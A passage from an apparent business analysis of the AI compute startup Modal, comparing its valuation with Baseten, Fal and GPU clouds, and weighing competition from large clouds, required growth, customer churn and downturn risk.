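Fal runs image, video and audio models, the kind of work that brought Modal its first large customers. Bessemer Venture Partners led the round that set Fal's latest valuation, according to *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B* (Rojas, 2026).

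Baseten's rise is the most striking. On 3 December it announced a $3 billion raise in two tranches, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) put its value at roughly $2 billion a year earlier and $5 billion in January. Bloomberg had reported in the autumn that Baseten planned to raise $2 billion, according to *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026).

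Baseten said its annual recurring revenue had tripled since its previous round. If so, its ratio of valuation to revenue fell by about a quarter. Much as at Modal, Baseten's valuation rose because its revenue did. To match Modal's ratio of 15.75, Baseten would need a revenue run rate of about $1.9 billion.

The comparison suggests that Modal's investors didn't overpay by the standards of the time. It is much weaker evidence that those standards were right, because the same few investors set several of the prices and could see what their competitors were paying. For example, Sands Capital and Wellington led Baseten's June round (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI infrastructure startup Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn valuation*). Sands then co-led Baseten's December round, which more than doubled the value, on paper, of the shares it already held. Accel was in a similar position at Modal.

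Listed GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and IREN are harder to compare with Modal because they have to pay for data centers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year to build, spread over five years. IREN's contract with Microsoft brings in about as much, at $9.7 million per megawatt a year. IREN knows what it will earn for five years, but when the contract ends it may have little left besides five-year-old chips.

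Modal has no such contract and no data centers to pay off. A fall in demand would reduce its revenue faster than IREN's, but Modal could stop renting most of its machines. Investors who pay a higher multiple for Modal are betting that its revenue will grow faster and that it can operate with much less capital.

### The large clouds sell the same things

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to Modal and also compete with it. Google's Cloud Run and Microsoft's Azure Container Apps offer GPUs by the second and can scale down to zero. Amazon's AgentCore runs agents' code in isolated sessions. Google's Kubernetes service also has snapshots, which speed up startup, so Modal can no longer rely on fast startup alone to keep competitors away.

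These companies also have a cost advantage because they own the machines. The $2.74 Modal pays Google for a GPU-hour includes Google's profit. If Google's own cost were $2 per GPU-hour, it would make a 37% margin by charging $3.50 and selling 90% of its hours. Modal would make 13% at the same price and share of hours sold.

But Google can only sell GPUs that are in its own data centers, whereas Modal can look for them in many clouds. A large cloud has little reason to send its customers to a competitor, so this advantage should last longer than any lead in startup time. It is worth more when GPUs are scarcer.

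The large cloud providers also help Modal sell. Many companies have committed to spending a certain amount with Amazon or Google, and Modal's larger customers can use that money to pay for Modal through the providers' online marketplaces. Modal is nearly free for a company that would otherwise have to spend the money on something it doesn't need. But the company's commitment is to the cloud provider, not to Modal, so it can spend the money on another product next year.

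### How much Modal has to grow

For the Series D investors to triple their money in five years, Modal would have to be worth about $47 billion by then, assuming it issued no more shares. If investors were then willing to pay 25 times annual profit, and Modal kept 15% of its revenue as profit after all expenses, it would need an annual profit of $1.9 billion on revenue of $12.6 billion.

A run rate of $12.6 billion would be 12.6 times October's, which means growth of about 66% a year for five years. Modal grew more than fifteenfold in the year before the round, and at its pace from May to October it would reach $12.6 billion in less than eleven months. This recent growth is the strongest argument for the price, because it could slow sharply and the investors would still do well.

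The calculation depends heavily on the profit margin. If competition left Modal with a margin of 5% instead of 15%, it would need about $38 billion in revenue, which would mean more than doubling its revenue every year for five years. A company that resells GPUs at a gross margin of 15% or 20% could easily end up with a 5% profit margin.

Modal would also need far more machines. An H100 that customers use around the clock brings in about $37,600 a year at Modal's list price, so $12.6 billion of revenue would require about 335,000 of them. Modal could reduce that number by selling more sandboxes, which need few GPUs. Even so, it seems unlikely that it could find enough chips by renting them a day at a time. It would probably have to sign longer contracts, which would expose it to the risk of falling prices that it now largely avoids.

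Pooling more customers should let Modal keep a smaller share of its GPUs idle, but the gain is limited. If Modal already sells 85% of its GPU hours, selling all of them would raise the margin in the table's cheaper case only from 25% to 36%. Any further increase would have to come from higher prices or cheaper machines.

### Customers who could leave

Modal bills mostly for usage, so a customer's bill rises when its users do more and falls when they lose interest. Baseten's net dollar retention topped 400%, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. Net dollar retention compares existing customers' current spending with what they spent earlier, usually a year before, so Baseten's customers had more than quadrupled their spending on average. Modal hasn't published a comparable number, but it serves a similar market and grew about as fast.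 Customers who increased their spending this quickly could reduce it just as quickly.

Modal's largest customers have the most reason to leave. At October's rent of $2.74 and Modal's price of $4.29, renting directly is cheaper for any customer that keeps its GPUs busy more than 64% of the time. *Modal GPU Pricing 2026*, published by Spheron, which rents out dedicated GPUs and competes for Modal's customers, puts the threshold closer to half the time.

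A customer that spends $10 million a year on H100s through Modal can run 266 of them around the clock. Renting those GPUs directly would cost about $6.4 million, and the $3.6 million saved could pay for a team of engineers to manage them. A customer with the same steady use that spends $200,000 a year will probably stay with Modal, because it could save at most $72,000, less than the salary of one engineer.

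Modal can respond with discounts. If it offered the large customer 20% off, the customer would save only about $1.6 million by leaving, and might save nothing after paying its engineers. But Modal's margin on that customer would fall from 29% to 11%, so Modal may be able to keep its largest customers but earn little from them.

A customer with uneven demand, such as Suno, has much less reason to leave, since its own machines would be idle for much of the day. AI labs that train with reinforcement learning are harder to predict. Their demand for sandboxes is extremely uneven, but they have skilled engineers and often have large data centers whose processors could run sandboxes.

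It is also getting easier for customers to leave Modal. Beam's software is open source, so customers can run the same kind of sandboxes and GPU functions in their own cloud accounts, which Modal doesn't offer. Beam argues that this limits what it can charge, because customers who find its price too high can run the software without Beam. Developers who use ComputeSDK's interface can switch between sandbox providers without rewriting their programs.

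Doing everything on Modal is convenient, especially for a small company. An AI developer who trains a model there, tests it in Modal's sandboxes and serves it to users from Modal has one bill, one way of writing programs, and data that doesn't have to move. This convenience is the usual reason given for expecting customers to stay. But large customers such as Ramp and Cognition have so far been willing to use Modal for only part of the work.

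### If AI investment slows

Modal depends on venture capital for its own funding and for part of its customers' spending. The link between investment and sales is even closer at two rivals, Baseten and Fal. Nvidia invested in both, and both rent machines that run on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money returns to it as sales.

Modal would have some protection in a downturn. It could return rented machines within days and would have little debt on data centers. If it stopped losing money on GPUs, $750 million would last a company with about 200 employees a long time. Companies that had bought too many chips would also be eager to rent them out cheaply. Modal might survive as a smaller company with better margins, but one worth far less than $15.75 billion.

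Venture investors showed no sign of such caution in early December. Baseten announced its $3 billion days after the reports of unsold servers and falling rents.
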